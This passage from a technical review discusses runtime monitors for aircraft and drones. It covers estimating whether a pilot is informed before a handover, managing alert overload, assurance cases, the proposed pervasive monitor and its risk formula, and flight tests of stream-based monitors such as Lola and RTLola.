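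The alert also changes the meaning of other evidence. With the earlier eye-tracker figures, a glance at the label raises the estimated probability that the pilot is informed from 50 to 76 percent, because the tracker records a glance from only 30 percent of misinformed pilots. If the label starts flashing and 90 percent of misinformed pilots look at it too, a glance raises the estimate only to 51 percent. The flashing may well inform the pilot, but a glance is now weak evidence that it has. An open question, such as what the autopilot will do at 120, is a better test than "Confirm rate mode", which contains the answer.

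Questions also add to the workload. A pilot who is talking to air traffic control may know the mode and still not answer, so the probability of silence measured in quiet conditions would be wrong. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest changing the type and frequency of alerts when people begin to respond more slowly. A monitor that uses response times as evidence would have to account for these changes.

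Trust changes more slowly. Pilots who learn that the monitor catches missed labels may read labels less carefully. If the share they missed rose from 10 to 20 percent, the estimate after a recorded glance should fall from 97 to 93 percent, which is below the threshold. A monitor that still used the old share would hand over to these pilots without asking them anything. Installing the monitor can therefore make earlier measurements outdated.

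### Several monitors at once

Goodloe warns that when something goes wrong in a complex system, many alerts often sound together and the operator has to sort them out. Monitors can also trigger conflicting responses. One might delay a handover because the pilot is misinformed, while another requires it because a sensor has failed.

Small software changes can reduce repeated or excess alerts. In the example, the deadline trigger would repeat its message every two seconds. Adolf and colleagues added a trigger to Lola that reports only the first violation, and another that reports only changes. The drone system of Cleland-Huang and colleagues always shows essential alerts. It ranks the others from 1 to 5 and displays them only if the total stays below a limit. With this kind of filtering, a handover monitor must check whether its question appeared on the screen, because the operator's silence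 is uninformative if the question was hidden.

Engineers can also prove that two responses never start together. Schirmer extended Lola with *assumptions* about the input data and *assertions* about the outputs, for example that a drone never brakes and opens its parachute at the same time. A program checks that the assertions hold whenever the assumptions do. One existing specification gave a laser sensor and an optical sensor trust scores that added up to 1, and selected any sensor with a score of at least 0.5. The check showed that it would select both sensors when each scored 0.5.

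Such a proof covers the responses but doesn't account for the demands they place on the pilot's attention. Ten questions that each take four seconds to answer occupy a pilot for 40 seconds, even if none of them conflict.

### Assurance of the human model

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. For the handover monitor, it would have to justify the list of hidden states, the probabilities in the equations and the response to each verdict. The monitor's estimate will sometimes be wrong, so the case would also have to show that the aircraft remains safe when the monitor makes an informed pilot wait or gives control to a misinformed one.

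Alves and colleagues explain that a state such as situation awareness emerges from the whole interaction, so only tests with the complete system are meaningful. Engineers therefore cannot verify it in the usual way, by breaking a requirement into smaller ones and verifying each part. Tests also usually run until something fails, whereas people can fail and then recover. Alves and colleagues recommend trials with pilots, followed by interviews, to find where the shared understanding between pilot and machine breaks down. They would also assume at the start that the pilot is not mentally engaged and needs time to catch up.

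Those trials have to include the monitor itself, because its alerts change behaviour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that evidence from one configuration or set of tasks doesn't automatically remain valid after a significant change. For example, a new display layout could change how often pilots miss a label.

The monitor can check some of its assumptions in flight. Schirmer shows how to turn assumptions into streams and start the checks that need more computation only when an assumption fails. This reduced computing time by up to 64 percent when all assumptions held, but increased it by up to 34 percent when all of them failed.

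Simple assumptions for the handover monitor are that the eye tracker works, the message is visible and the pilot isn't speaking on the radio. If one fails, the monitor can ignore the estimate and require an explicit answer.

The probabilities are harder to check because nobody can observe the belief, but they also predict observable behavior. Under the example's figures, 24 percent of pilots who start at 39 percent should answer correctly within the first two seconds. If only 5 percent do across an airline's flights, the model is wrong. A match would be weaker evidence, because a model can predict the answers correctly and still misjudge the beliefs behind them.

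### Pervasive monitoring

Alves and colleagues propose a *pervasive monitor*, which does not need to estimate beliefs. It would be separate from all other functions of the aircraft. It would compare the state of the whole aircraft, including the results of the pilot's actions, with models of safe flight based on regulations and handbooks. When it found unsafe behaviour, it would intervene with commands that keep the aircraft within much narrower limits.

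They estimate its benefit with a formula:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ · F · M + c₂ · A

F is the probability that the pilot and automation together bring the aircraft into an unsafe condition, M is the probability that the monitor misses it, and A is the probability of a false alarm. The penalties for a missed danger and a false alarm are c₁ and c₂. Alves and colleagues suggest rough targets of at most 0.1 for M and one false alarm per aircraft per year, which makes A about 0.0001 per hour.

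The target for false alarms is demanding. A monitor that wrongly blocks 5 percent of safe handovers, with one handover per hour, would produce 500 times as many false alarms as the target allows. Twenty separate monitors that each met the target would still together produce a false alarm every two or three weeks.

On AZA545, a pervasive monitor would need no eye tracker. It would react when the aircraft came too close to flight level 120 without slowing its descent, whatever the pilot believed. But it would react later than a handover monitor, which could correct the misunderstanding at flight level 135. An aircraft could use both, with the pervasive monitor protecting against errors in the human model. Alves and colleagues did not build a pervasive monitor. They call designing one a daunting challenge and advise starting with a small set of rules.

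### Monitors that have flown

Stream-based monitors have worked in flight tests. Goodloe reports flights in which Copilot monitors compared redundant sensors and tolerated a faulty one that sent different values to different computers. Adolf and colleagues used Lola to analyse flight logs from DLR's unmanned aircraft, and ran it live on a flight computer on a test rig.

Schirmer's thesis, which DLR published in 2026, adds several flight tests. On a 15.5-kilogram drone that flew over mannequins, an RTLola monitor checked a learned program's detections of people in camera images against objects detected by lidar. It confirmed correct detections and rejected a false one. Another monitor checked whether a drone stayed within ten metres of its planned path and reached each of ten waypoints in time. It reported that the drone was late at one waypoint and never came within the required five metres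 of the last. A third monitor, which ran on an FPGA with guaranteed limits on time and memory, monitored the geofence.

None of these monitors estimated an operator's state, such as what a pilot knew, although a human pilot was ready to take over from the drone that flew over the mannequins, and Schirmer suggests that path monitoring improves the awareness of a safety pilot on the ground.

The thesis does include one analysis of people. Thirteen participants each tried 25 times to fly a simulated drone through six waypoints with a joystick. A program divided the recorded flights into stages and scored each one. Few participants managed the second stage, probably because an obstacle stood next to the waypoint. The analysis took place after the flights and used only the drone's position, so it shows where people failed but not what they had misunderstood.
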